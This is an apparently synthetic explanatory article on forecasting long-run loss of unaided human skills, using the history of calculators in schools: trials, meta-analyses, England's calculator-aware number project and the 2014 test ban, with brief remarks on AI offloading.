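# Forecasting long-run loss of human skills from the history of calculators and other thinking tools

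## Skill loss, cognitive offloading and what past tools can show

When a tool takes over a mental task, people may keep the old skill, let it fade, or stop teaching it. Calculators in school mathematics are the best-documented example, and others include navigation, flying and accounting. Forecasting long-run skill loss means using such histories to estimate how well people decades from now will do a task without the tool.

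To work out 544 ÷ 34 on paper by long division, a pupil starts with the first two digits, 54, and sees that 34 goes into 54 once. She writes down 1, subtracts 34 to leave 20, and brings down the final 4 to make 204. Since 34 goes into 204 exactly six times, the answer is 16. Dutch schools also teach a method that works with the whole number instead of its separate digits. The pupil subtracts ten 34s (340) from 544 to leave 204, then subtracts three 34s (102) twice, and adds 10, 3 and 3 to get 16. *Training Can Increase Students’ Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance* (Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten, 2018) describes these procedures alongside an informal one, in which the pupil works up through multiples of 34 (340, 442, 544) until she reaches 544.

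Long division could disappear while everyone went on dividing correctly by another written method. Its disappearance might not even reduce understanding much, since a pupil can work out 544 ÷ 34 by following the steps perfectly while treating the 54 in 544 as fifty-four, when it stands for 540. The skill that matters for a forecast is the ability to do such a division by any written method, without a calculator.

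The question has become pressing for AI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), existing studies mostly measure immediate performance and short-term retention, which leaves the effects over decades open. An answer would also bear on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

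### Offloading, and what it might wear away

Using a calculator for division is a case of cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires and so lowers its mental demand. Their everyday examples are tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and programming a phone with a reminder. The definition also covers pencil and paper. A pupil who writes down 204 no longer has to hold it in mind, which is why Fagginger Auer and colleagues expected written steps to help most where working memory, the capacity to hold and handle information for a short time, is small. "Unaided performance" therefore always means performance without some particular tool, and in arithmetic it means working without a calculator but with pencil and paper.

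Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, separate skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills are learned and specific to a task, like arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, while basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, underlie skills of every sort. They expect offloading to damage skills, because people acquire and retain skills through practice, but they are much less sure that it will damage basic abilities. In cognitive training experiments, people who practise a task get better at that task and at little else, so Cash and colleagues reason that giving up practice may have narrow effects too. That inference is plausible but uncertain, since schooling does seem to change basic abilities modestly. They leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading from early childhood, would do.

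### How a skill disappears

Skill atrophy is the weakening, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. For example, an adult who divided fluently at eleven may forget the steps of long division after thirty years with a calculator. If schools never teach written division to a whole generation, that is a failure to acquire the skill rather than atrophy.

Atrophy and failure to learn a skill lower a population's ability at different speeds. If every school stopped teaching written division tomorrow, adults would keep whatever skill they had, and the population's average would fall over half a century or more as younger people replaced older ones. A survey of adults ten years later would show little change. The remedies also differ. A refresher may restore an atrophied skill, although Cash and colleagues still count the value and right frequency of refresher training among the open questions.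 Someone who never acquired the skill has to learn it from the beginning, with a teacher who has it.

That teacher may not exist, because institutions can lose skills too. A school system that wants to bring back written division needs people who can explain it, books that cover it and room in the timetable. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger for professions and organisations, whose members forget how to work without a system just as their reliance on it becomes entrenched. Individual teachers can preserve a skill for a while. By 2004 almost every Dutch primary school used textbooks that left out long division, yet 41% of teachers reported in the national assessment that they still taught it (Hickendorff, Heiser and colleagues, 2009, *Solution Strategies and Achievement in Dutch Complex Arithmetic*). A skill preserved only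 by such teachers will probably last about as long as their careers.

"Deskilling" is the usual word for these effects, but writers use it inconsistently. Natali and colleagues trace the classical notion to Braverman's 1974 work on splitting jobs into standardised tasks that need less expertise. They use the word only for the decline of skills a professional already has, and call blocked learning "upskilling inhibition". Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use "never-skilling" for failing to form a competence at all, and add "mis-skilling" for learning a flawed competence that looks like the real thing. Mis-skilling matters little in the history of calculators, since a calculator gives the right answer for the numbers someone keys in, but it may matter more with tools that make mistakes.

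Here deskilling means a fall in the skill of an occupation or a population, through atrophy, failure to acquire skills, or both. An occupation can therefore deskill without any of its members losing skill, if trained people retire and untrained people replace them.

### Scores with the tool and scores without it

Suppose two classes take a division test with calculators and both get 95% of the answers right, although only one class can divide on paper. Because the calculator does the dividing, pupils would score about the same whatever their unaided skill, so the scores don't show how well they can divide alone.

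Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, gave this distinction its standard wording. Effects *with* a computer are improvements in performance while a person is using it, whereas effects *of* a computer are lasting changes in the person. Skill loss is an effect of the second kind, so detecting it requires testing people without the tool.

In *Learning versus performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed research on motor and verbal learning and called performance during instruction "often an unreliable index" of lasting learning. People sometimes learn without visibly improving, or improve during practice but keep little of the gain. Some ways of practising improve one while harming the other, and learners often mistake performance for learning. Forecasters therefore want results from tests taken without the tool, some time after practice has ended.

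The aided score is still useful. A shopkeeper who always has a calculator at work might reasonably care only about that score. The unaided score matters when the tool fails, when someone has to notice that its output is wrong, or when later learning builds on the skill. How often those situations arise is a separate question from how far the skill has fallen.

### Experiments, repeated assessments and reversals of policy

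In an experiment, researchers assign pupils at random to use a tool or go without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in ability, home background and everything else, so a later gap in unaided scores must come from the tool or from chance. Experiments identify causes more directly than any other evidence, but only for the comparison the researchers set up. Fagginger Auer and colleagues randomly assigned 147 Dutch sixth-graders of below-average attainment to two kinds of training in division, each given in three individual fifteen-minute sessions. One group had to write out its calculations and got a step-by-step plan when an answer was wrong. The other practised freely and heard only whether the answer was right. Both groups improved considerably, and by similar amounts, when they retook the same test a month later, so the plan apparently added little to plain practice.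 It is harder to say what caused the shared improvement, because no group went without training and all the pupils had their ordinary mathematics lessons in the meantime.

The bigger problem for forecasting is that an experiment lasting a few weeks, or even a school year, cannot reproduce a country in which every pupil has had a calculator since early childhood and the teachers grew up with one too.

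Repeated assessments cover that longer stretch by giving the same or linked questions to comparable samples of pupils years apart. Hickendorff and colleagues analysed a Dutch case in which 574 pupils at the end of primary school answered ten division problems in 1997, and 1,044 pupils each answered between three and eight of a set of thirteen in 2004. The comparison depends on the four problems that appeared in both years. If pupils of equal skill find a shared question equally hard in either year, then a change in its success rate reflects a change in the pupils, and researchers can use the shared questions to estimate how hard the others are and put both years on one scale. Hickendorff and colleagues acknowledge that four is a small number of questions for this purpose. Procedures can also change between assessments. In 2004, pupils got more explicit instructions that they could use the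 blank space for written working.

An assessment of this sort can show that a national change happened and how large it was, but not why, since textbooks, lesson time, teachers' habits and calculators may all have changed between the two dates. Comparing the methods pupils used helps only partly. Hickendorff and colleagues found that pupils who wrote nothing down did much worse, but pupils had chosen their own methods and it was mainly the weaker ones who wrote nothing, so the comparison was partly between stronger and weaker pupils. Because the assessment tests children of the same age each time, it can detect that children are failing to acquire a skill, but not that adults are forgetting it.

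Sometimes a government encourages a tool and later restricts it, as England did with calculators in primary schools. If unaided scores fall after the tool arrives and recover after it is restricted, an unrelated cause is less likely than if scores had only fallen, because it would have had to come and go on the same schedule. A reversal is also the only one of these sources that can show whether a loss can be undone across a whole country. But governments reverse course when results look bad, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. Governments also often change the syllabus and the test at the same time. Banning calculators from a test changes what it measures, so scores from before and after the ban are comparable only on parts of the test that never allowed calculators.

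### Effect size

Studies use different tests with different numbers of marks, so researchers convert their results to a common scale called an effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If a test has an average of 50 marks and a standard deviation of 10, a teaching method that raises the average to 52 has an effect size of 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2.

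If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves the average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, a gain of 7.9 percentile points. von Hippel's *Multiply by 37* estimates the change in percentile points by multiplying the effect size by 37, which gives 7.4 here. For pupils in the middle three-fifths of the distribution, the estimate is within 1.6 points of the exact figure for effects of up to 0.8.

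Von Hippel also gives benchmarks from education research. Interventions in the bottom third for effectiveness move pupils up by no more than 2 percentile points, those in the middle third by 2 to 7, and those in the top third by more than 7. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations just reaches the top third, although it sounds small. A fall of one standard deviation takes the average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 16th. Dutch results in written multiplication and division fell by more than that between 1987 and 2004.

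An effect size depends on who is in the sample, because it is the gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A two-mark gain is an effect size of 0.2 when the standard deviation is 10, but 0.4 in a group of more similar pupils with a standard deviation of 5, although they learned no more. Comparing a study of low attainers with a study of whole classes therefore needs some care. Effect sizes from tests with and without calculators also measure different things, even when the numbers are similar.

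### Forecasting from similar cases

No society has yet used AI assistants for forty years, and *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) identifies the lack of long-term studies, especially of adults and professionals, as a large gap in the research. Without a direct record, forecasters can start from similar past cases. They choose cases that resemble the new one, note how each ended, take the share that ended in a given way as a starting estimate, and then adjust for whatever is unusual about the new case. If skill fell sharply in three of five comparable cases, the starting estimate is 60%. This estimate does not depend on any one theory of how skills decay, and it discourages forecasters from treating each new tool as unprecedented.

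The estimate's main weakness is the choice of cases. There are only five, so leaving out one in which skill fell lowers the estimate to 50%, and leaving out one in which skill held raises it to 75%. Researchers also tend to measure skills that somebody was already worried about, so the documented cases probably overstate how often tools cause losses. The cases are not fully independent either. Hickendorff and colleagues describe the reform of mathematics teaching as an international movement with common trends, so several countries that took up similar ideas in the same decades amount to fewer separate trials than the number of countries suggests.

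Forecasters need to define skill loss before they count cases of it. If a country's pupils switched from long division to repeated subtraction and still divided just as accurately, they lost a procedure but kept the skill of division. A forecaster who counts this as skill loss will get a higher rate than one who doesn't.

AI may not be comparable to calculators. People offloaded memory to notebooks, computation to calculators and navigation to maps, but they can also offload summarising, analysis, idea generation and decision-making to AI, as TIME (2026) reported. Since people offload particular tasks, one response is to treat AI as many separate tools and ask whether each task resembles a past case. The distinction between skills and basic abilities gives this approach some support. It works less well if the offloaded skills depend on one another, or if people also let AI judge which skills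 are worth keeping. With calculators, teachers and education ministries made that judgement themselves.

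## Classroom experiments with calculators since the 1970s

Teachers and ministries deciding which arithmetic skills to keep had a lot of research to consult. The main reviews include studies from as early as 1969, and about 150 studies had been done by 1982. Most compared pupils who used calculators in mathematics lessons with pupils who did not.

### A typical trial

*Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities* reports an experiment with six existing sixth-grade classes, 175 pupils in all, at two schools. At each school, the researcher randomly assigned two classes to use calculators and one to use only pencil and paper. Both groups studied the same material for 25 days, in lessons of 30 to 50 minutes. Pupils took the same tests of decimals and metric measurement before the lessons, at the end, and again some time later to measure retention.

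The calculator classes spent at most about 21 hours in these lessons. The researcher randomised six classes rather than 175 individual pupils, so one unusually good teacher in a pencil-and-paper class could have made the calculator look harmful.

Researchers also had to decide whether to allow calculators in the final test. About two-thirds did not, according to *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000), which summarised the earlier reviews by Marilyn Suydam of Ohio State University.

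### Counting results

Suydam counted how many studies came out each way. Her first review, in 1976, covered 24 studies, most of them poorly designed and many with small samples and short treatments. By 1980 she had found 75. Barton, in *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students*, gave the tally as 47 comparisons with no significant difference, 43 in which the calculator group did better and five in which it did worse. *Lets Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986), an article written to calm teachers' fears, also cited Suydam and reported that calculator users did as well or better in 97% of comparisons.

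"As well or better" is generous, because it counts every failure to find a difference in the calculator's favour. Suppose using calculators lowers pupils' unaided scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take the average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 40th. A trial with 60 pupils in each group would miss that loss about seven times in ten, even if the researcher assigned each pupil individually. So the 47 comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that calculators did no harm. The 43 to 5 split is better evidence, since small samples alone would not favour one side.

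*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (Roberts, 1980) reviewed 34 studies from elementary school to college. According to Ellington, half of the elementary-school studies found significant gains in computation, although none of them let pupils use calculators in the final test. In junior high and high school, six of eleven reports found gains in computation. Only one elementary study and two studies of older pupils found gains in understanding or in attitudes to mathematics.

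The gains appeared in computation, which is a little surprising because people expected calculators to erode that skill. Perhaps pupils used calculators to check their written answers, or got through more exercises in the same time, but the reviews do not settle this.

### Averaging effect sizes

Counting leaves out the size of each difference. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, instead converted the results of 79 reports into 529 effect sizes and averaged them, a method called meta-analysis. The reports covered kindergarten to Grade 12, but evidence was most plentiful for Grades 3 to 9 and very scarce before Grade 3. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in 1986, and they became the standard reference. Of the later studies that Ellington collected, 70% cited Hembree's work.

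Most of the reports Hembree analyzed were doctoral dissertations, which makes publication bias a less serious problem. Journals tend to prefer striking results, but university libraries keep dissertations whatever their results.

Ellington's dissertation updated this work with 53 studies from 1984 to June 2000, and the version published in 2003 covers 54. Ellington's results are not a fully independent check because she followed Hembree's procedure and Dessart supervised both dissertations. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) lists the main effect sizes from the two published papers side by side. A positive number means the calculator group did better.

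| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart, 1986 | Ellington, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without calculators | 0.14 (57 studies) | −0.02 (14 studies) |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | 0.64 (29 studies) | 0.41 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 (33 studies) | 0.22 (12 studies) |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 (56 studies) | 0.20 (12 studies) |

In the 1986 results, the average pupil from a calculator class scored at about the 74th percentile of the comparison group when the test allowed calculators and at about the 55th when it didn't, so most of the advantage depended on having a calculator during the test.

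By 2003, pupils who had used calculators no longer had a small advantage when working without them, at least in computation. Ellington's average effect was 0.17 for a broader measure that combines computation with understanding of concepts. This is higher than the averages for computation alone (−0.02) and concepts alone (−0.05), presumably because different studies reported different measures. Fourteen studies are too few to distinguish a true effect of zero from a slight gain or loss. Hodgen and colleagues give Ellington's results more weight than Hembree and Dessart's because calculators and pupils' familiarity with them had changed greatly. The early gains may have come partly from the novelty of the device.

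The two analyses also differ on weaker pupils. Hembree and Dessart found an average difference of −0.11 for low attainers tested without calculators, which was not statistically significant across 13 studies. Ellington found that the paper-and-pencil skills of low-ability pupils improved in all grades, while those of high-ability pupils did not change.

Both results are only as reliable as the trials behind them. Ellington did not exclude reports for flawed design, so the average could include both careful and careless experiments.

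### The Grade 4 exception

Hembree reported one clear exception to the positive findings. In Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten, sustained calculator use appeared to harm the basic skills of average pupils. Across seven studies, the effect size was −0.15, which was statistically significant and equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 44th.

One explanation is that calculators may have displaced practice at the wrong time, since American schools of the period generally expected pupils to master the multiplication facts in Grade 4. In a later experiment that fits this explanation, Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz found that calculator use made no difference to elementary pupils who already had a solid grasp of multiplication, but harmed the performance of pupils who struggled with it (Education Week, 2008).

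Barton's summary of Hembree and Dessart's results mentions no apparent effect on low-ability fourth-graders, only on average ones. This is a problem for the timing explanation, because if timing were the only cause, the weakest pupils should have suffered most. But with so few studies, a null result for one subgroup is weak evidence.

Barton reports that average fourth-graders with calculators also did better at problem solving than those without. They may have gained this skill and lost some arithmetic because they spent less lesson time on computation and more on problems. If so, a forecaster would still have to record a loss of unaided arithmetic, but the remedy would be to rebalance lesson time.

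It could also be luck. Someone who tests ten grades separately at the usual 5% significance level has about a 22% chance of finding "significant" harm in at least one, even if calculators make no difference in any. The chance is smaller if calculators help in most grades, as Hembree's averages suggest.

Later syntheses did not find the Grade 4 exception again, but they were poorly suited to detecting it. Brian Smith's update in the 1990s, which covered studies from 1984 to 1995, found no significant effect on achievement in Grades 4, 5 and 6. According to Ellington, however, Smith had only 54 effect sizes for all grades and outcomes together, so few can have come from Grade 4. Ellington found that average pupils' calculation skills without calculators neither rose nor fell, but this result combines kindergarten to Grade 8 and could hide a modest loss in a single grade.

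Surveys give some further reason to think that pupils' age matters. Hodgen and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2007 round of TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test. In Year 5, the English equivalent of Grade 4, attainment was significantly lower in countries with unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it. In Year 9, pupils in the unrestricted countries did better than those in countries with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that calculators were the cause.

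In the Leverhulme Numeracy Research Programme, a long-running English study, pupils whose teachers let them use calculators on most days had lower attainment, but so did pupils who rarely had access to them. If calculators simply harmed children of this age, the rare users should have done best.

The Grade 4 result is therefore a plausible warning about introducing the tool before pupils have learned the skill, but seven studies and no clear replication are not enough to establish it.

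### Graphing calculators and computer algebra

From the late 1980s, researchers began studying more powerful devices. Graphing calculators draw the curve of a function, and computer algebra systems solve equations and simplify expressions. These tools replace the written procedures of secondary-school and college mathematics much as a basic calculator replaces long division.

In an early review of graphing calculators, Penglase and Arnold (1996) called the evidence "elusive and conflicting", but they found fairly consistent gains in understanding graphs and in spatial visualisation. Some students, however, told researchers they worried about becoming dependent on the calculator and losing their paper-and-pencil skills.

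Barton reviewed 52 comparisons of students with and without graphing technology or computer algebra, in courses from beginning algebra to calculus. Of 88 results on conceptual understanding, 66 significantly favoured the technology group and two favoured the control group. But of 51 results on procedural skill, meaning algebra and calculus done by hand, nine favoured the technology group, nine favoured the control group, and 33 showed no significant difference.

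Of the 51 results on procedural skill, nine were significant in each direction. If the technology never affected it, chance would produce only one or two significant results each way. The results suggest that some courses strengthened students' written algebra and others weakened it, so the average hides both effects. This inference is shaky because several results often came from the same study and are not independent.

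Calculators may also explain less of the gains in understanding than the count implies. Some studies used the same curriculum, textbook, homework, exams and teacher for both groups, and Barton notes that most of these found no significant difference in overall achievement. The mixed results in other studies may be due to how instructors redesigned their courses.

King's 1997 meta-analysis of college mathematics separated tests that allowed technology from tests that did not. When the exam allowed it, students who had used technology in their course did significantly better on procedures than the control group. When the exam excluded it, they did slightly worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. Basic calculators produced a similar gap between aided and unaided scores, but the unaided scores did not fall below the control group's.

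### Two readings of the same research

The National Mathematics Advisory Panel's *Final Report* (2008), written for the US government, was far more selective than the meta-analyses. Only 11 studies met its criteria for rigour, and all but one were at least 20 years old. The panel found that using calculators for up to a year had limited or no impact on calculation, problem solving or the development of concepts. It also said that there was too little adequate research to tell whether several years of calculator use, starting in the early grades, helped or harmed pupils.

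The panel also cautioned that fluency in computation will suffer to the extent that calculators impede automaticity, the ability to calculate quickly and without effort. The 11 studies did not test whether calculators impede it over the relevant period. Algebra teachers whom the panel surveyed were nonetheless concerned about calculator use in earlier grades. The panel asked for high-quality research on both short-term and long-term effects.

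England's Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds and reviews education research, reached a more confident conclusion. In a review it commissioned, Hodgen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as high and concluded that calculator use does not in general hinder arithmetic. They advised against daily use in primary school and recommended more frequent, unrestricted access in secondary school. The EEF's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* added the condition that teachers must teach mental methods alongside the calculator.

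The foundation and the panel disagree less than they seem to. The foundation wanted to know whether teachers of nine- to fourteen-year-olds could safely use calculators in lessons, and dozens of trials bear on that. The panel's reservation was about using them throughout childhood. Hodgen and colleagues themselves note that most of Ellington's studies tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and that too few examined retention or transfer to other subjects to support any conclusion about either.

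### From a few weeks to several decades

Calculators did no harm in the trials, but the trials were short and small losses can add up. The results therefore don't show that unaided arithmetic won't suffer forty years after calculators arrive.

If regular calculator use lowered unaided skill by 0.05 standard deviations a year, the loss after eight years of school would be 0.4, enough to move the average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 34th. A 25-day trial, about a seventh of a school year, would show a loss of about 0.007. Even an average of 57 trials with 60 pupils in each group would not reveal that loss, because such an average can reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more. Any novelty effect would also outweigh the loss. A trial of an AI tutor that lasts a few weeks has the same limitation.

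Nothing in the data points to a steady loss of this kind. The early average effect was positive, and the later one was close to zero. Projects in which children used calculators for years showed no obvious harm either. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) reports that pupils with long experience of calculators in an Australian project improved in their understanding of number, especially place value, while England's calculator-aware curriculum project had no clear overall effect on later results. But it also warns that such comparisons are few and are confounded by access to calculators at home, which probably depends on family background. The teachers in these projects had also built lessons around the calculator with some care. This evidence makes a large hidden loss less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

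Home calculators also make the ordinary trials harder to interpret. *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) reports a national assessment in which 75% of American nine-year-olds, 80% of thirteen-year-olds and 85% of seventeen-year-olds owned a calculator or had one available. Trials from that period compared lessons with and without calculators at a time when most children could use one after school. If home use had already weakened both groups' skills equally, comparing the groups would not show the loss.

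Control pupils who owned calculators did not necessarily use them regularly for arithmetic, and most practice in written calculation takes place in school. Ellington, drawing on Suydam's work, reports that in the early 1980s fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high school teachers gave pupils access to calculators in mathematics lessons. The calculator and control groups therefore probably did differ in calculator use, though home use would have reduced the difference somewhat. Trials from the early 1970s had cleaner control groups, since a basic calculator still cost nearly $50 in 1974 and few homes had one, but some of those trials were among the worst designed.

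To isolate the calculator's effect, researchers usually gave both groups the same teaching and added the calculator for only one. The hardest problem to answer is that this design cannot measure the effect of changing the curriculum. Hembree's favourable conclusion applies specifically to calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". When a whole country adopts calculators, the teaching may change too, because textbook publishers can drop topics and teachers can spend the time on something else. There were early signs of this. In a 1981 review of 26 documents, Rabe noted that teachers whose pupils used calculators became more selective about which paper-and-pencil skills they required pupils to master.

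By 1982, Suydam had reviewed 33 studies that combined calculators with specially written teaching materials. None found a negative effect on achievement, and roughly half found significant gains, so changing the curriculum need not do harm. But those materials were written for teaching with calculators, and cutting written division from the timetable is a different change.

The trials give fair grounds for expecting unaided arithmetic to hold up for as long as schools teach it, but they provide no evidence about how long that will be. If schools stop teaching division and pupils stop learning it, defenders of calculators can argue that the schools' decision is to blame, not the calculator. Even if they are right, a forecast has to include that decision, since people may well make it because calculators exist.

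## England: calculators encouraged, then banned from tests at age eleven

Most calculator trials kept written calculation in the syllabus, but in 1986 a group of English primary schools began letting six-year-olds use calculators whenever they liked and stopped teaching the standard written methods. National policy later moved the other way, and in 2014 the government banned calculators from the mathematics tests that children take at eleven.

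The 1986 experiment built on ideas that already had some official support. In 1982 a government committee under W. H. Cockcroft concluded, mostly from American research, that calculators did not harm basic computation. It wanted every school to have them by 1985. *Who is being sensible about calculators?*, a 1997 paper by Foxman and Duffin, traces the more radical idea to two English articles of the late 1970s, by Girling and Plunkett. They expected mental calculation to matter more and the standard written methods to decline and possibly disappear. Plunkett cited a 1975 study in which eleven-year-olds already did over half of the calculations by non-standard methods.

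### Number lessons without the written methods

Hilary Shuard directed the Calculator-Aware Number project (CAN), which ran from 1986 to 1992 in 15 primary schools in England and Wales (Boorman, 2015, *Should primary school children be ‘calculator aware’ or ‘calculator beware’?*). *Towards a calculator-aware number curriculum* (Ruthven, 2009) sets out the project's five principles. Lessons were practical and investigational. Teachers encouraged children to explore how numbers work and to share their mental methods. Every child always had a calculator and decided when to use it. Teachers did not teach the traditional written methods, so children used the calculator when they could not do a calculation mentally.

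Shuard's team was planning a failure to acquire written arithmetic, and hoped that stronger mental arithmetic would more than make up for it.

In one lesson a young child had to find what to subtract from 67 to leave 18. The child guessed 40, keyed in 67 − 40, saw 27 and raised the guess. Another child wrote two thousand and ten as 200010. Her teacher used the calculator to show her that 2000 + 6 makes 2006 and 2000 + 13 makes 2013. She then tried similar additions herself until she could key in such numbers directly.

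Teachers could also use calculators to help children give up a slow method. Ruthven gives the example of pupils who add 10 by counting on in ones. They first add 10 to many numbers on the calculator and look at what changes, then predict each answer before the calculator shows it, and finally try to beat someone using a calculator.

Bierhoff, who compared British primary textbooks with German and Swiss ones in 1996, thought such activities taught very little, because a pupil whose calculator produces the sequence 91, 81, 71, 61 contributes hardly more than if the teacher had dictated it. Ruthven replied that the value depends on the task. To make the calculator produce the sequence, a pupil must first realise that it comes from subtracting 10 repeatedly, whereas a pupil continuing it on paper can just copy the pattern of the digits. Both points seem right, which implies that the results depended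 heavily on how well teachers designed the tasks.

The first evaluations were favourable. In one of the project's four clusters of schools, the first group of CAN children did better in mathematics than children elsewhere, and the second group did better by a smaller margin. But the tests left out the standard written methods, which the comparison schools had spent much of their time teaching. The project made a loss of skill in these methods almost certain, and the evaluations could not detect it. Shuard's team itself warned that it could not equate conditions in the two sets of schools.

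### The follow-up study

Ruthven, Rousham and Chaplin later studied children who had started at these schools after the project and its extra support had ended. They compared these children's national assessment results at ages seven and eleven with those of children at matched schools that had never taken part, allowing for each pupil's general attainment.

At seven, pupils at the former project schools were more likely to have high mathematics results and also more likely to have low ones. Teachers' comments suggested that open-ended tasks stretched the children who were doing well but gave less structured help to those making poor progress. By eleven, the two sets of schools showed no substantial difference in national assessments or in specially written tests of number concepts. Pupils in both sets enjoyed number work equally, though those at the former project schools had a higher opinion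 of mental calculation.

Pupils from the former project schools also calculated mentally more often. The researchers interviewed 29 of them and 27 pupils from the other schools as they worked through a set of number problems. Of the former project pupils, 38% solved every problem mentally, compared with 19% of the others. Asked for the cost of five 19p stamps, 55% of the former project pupils split the calculation up efficiently, for instance by taking five 20s and subtracting 5. Only 22% of the others did so, and more of them wrote the sum out in columns.

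The groups are small, with the 38% and 19% representing 11 and 5 pupils. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. The difference on the stamps problem is harder to attribute to chance, but pupils with the same teacher tend to use similar methods, so the 56 pupils provide somewhat less evidence than 56 independent observations would.

Another problem showed that a calculator is little help to someone who cannot interpret its answer. The researchers asked how many 42-seat coaches 313 people would need and how many places would be left over. About 60% of pupils used a calculator at some point. One girl got 7.452380952, assumed she had pressed the wrong key, did it again, and then tried 42 ÷ 313. A boy read the same display as seven coaches with four places to spare. Others multiplied 42 by 7, got 19 less than 313, and mistook the 19 people without seats for 19 spare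 places. One girl tried 12 coaches, then 10, then 8, and correctly answered eight coaches with 23 places left.

Ruthven does not blame CAN for these mistakes, because national reforms reached the schools before the follow-up pupils could receive the full CAN teaching. Teachers told the researchers that they had reintroduced standard written methods and sometimes forbade calculators. So the study compared two groups that had both learned written arithmetic, one of them at schools that kept some of CAN's habits. Nobody has tracked into adulthood a large group of English children who never learned the written methods, which is the comparison needed for a long-run forecast.

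The study found that easy access to calculators does not necessarily lead children to use them. Teachers at the former project schools taught mental methods explicitly and expected pupils to use calculators responsibly, and their pupils calculated in their heads more often than pupils at the other schools.

### The turn back in the 1990s

While CAN was still running, the government was writing England's first national curriculum. A working group set up in 1987 recommended leaving out targets for written multiplication and division. Boorman reports that the minister overruled much of the group's plan, gave written methods more emphasis and warned teachers about the "risks" of calculators. The curriculum still allowed calculators, with a suggested starting age of seven, but schools could no longer drop written methods as CAN had.

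International comparisons added to the doubts, although Foxman and Duffin concluded that calculator policy and national performance had little or no correlation. In a 1991 survey, England and the United States scored low in number and had fairly liberal calculator policies, while Switzerland and Korea scored very well and kept calculators out of lessons until late in secondary school. France and the Soviet Union also did well without banning calculators.

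England's own results were also unclear. In national surveys, pupils' number scores fell between 1982 and 1987, as calculators spread through schools. Scores in probability and statistics rose over the same period, so the cause may have been a change in what schools taught. England's number scores were already low in 1981, before most schools had calculators. Within the surveys, higher scorers tended to have more experience with calculators, perhaps because they came from better-off homes.

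Jones and Tanner (1998) made a more direct comparison by giving a test without calculators to more than 1,500 pupils at the start of Year 8, when they were twelve. The test included questions like those in studies from before calculators were common in schools. Pupils did about as well as earlier pupils in number and decimals, but worse in fractions, whose place in the curriculum had since changed. The questions were not identical to the earlier ones, and a small decline could have gone unnoticed. Still, after about two decades of cheap calculators, there was no clear decline in the unaided arithmetic that the curriculum continued to emphasise.

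One reason may be that pupils seldom used calculators at school. Surveys found that primary teachers supported calculators in principle but avoided them in practice. In the late 1990s an article in Tes, a magazine for teachers, reported that only about 10% of primary schools used them. Forecasters relying on official documents would have counted England as an early and enthusiastic adopter, even though most of its young children still did their sums by hand.

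Policy still moved further towards mental arithmetic. In 1995 some schools in Barking and Dagenham, in east London, began using Swiss methods that stressed fluent mental calculation and allowed no calculators in those lessons. The government's numeracy pilots, which began in 1996, drew on these methods. By then some official test papers no longer allowed calculators. Foxman and Duffin thought that two approaches had proved effective: teaching mental calculation before allowing calculators, and developing the two together, as CAN did. They added that Britain had not tried either one widely. Because Duffin was CAN's evaluator, her favourable view of its approach should carry somewhat less weight.

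### The 2011 review and the ban

In November 2011 Nick Gibb, the schools minister, announced that a review of the national curriculum would consider calculators in primary schools. *Use of calculators in primary schools to be reviewed* (Department for Education, 2011) sets out his argument that children who used calculators too young came to depend on them and never mastered the arithmetic that later mathematics requires. One in five eleven-year-olds had missed the expected level in that year's tests. Ofsted, the school inspectorate, had found that most of the 20 successful primary schools it looked at introduced calculators only for the oldest pupils, and then just for checking answers. Gibb also pointed to Singapore, Hong Kong and Massachusetts, which scored well and limited calculators in the early years.

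The Ofsted finding would be stronger if the inspectors had compared those 20 schools with less successful ones. If weak schools also reserved calculators for the final year, the practice cannot explain the success.

The review concluded in June 2012 that schools should introduce calculators only near the end of primary school, and only to pupils who were secure in written and mental arithmetic. That November Elizabeth Truss, the education and childcare minister, announced that from 2014 eleven-year-olds would not be allowed calculators in their tests. The most widely reported figure, from the 2007 TIMSS survey, was that 98% of English ten-year-olds were allowed calculators in mathematics lessons, against an international average of 46%.

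Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* (2012) confirmed both numbers and found that England restricted calculators less than any other country in the survey. The figures were based on teachers' reports of whether they permitted calculators, so a teacher who let pupils check their answers with one twice a year would have counted the same as one who handed them out every day. The 98% shows that few teachers forbade calculators but doesn't measure how much pupils depended on them.

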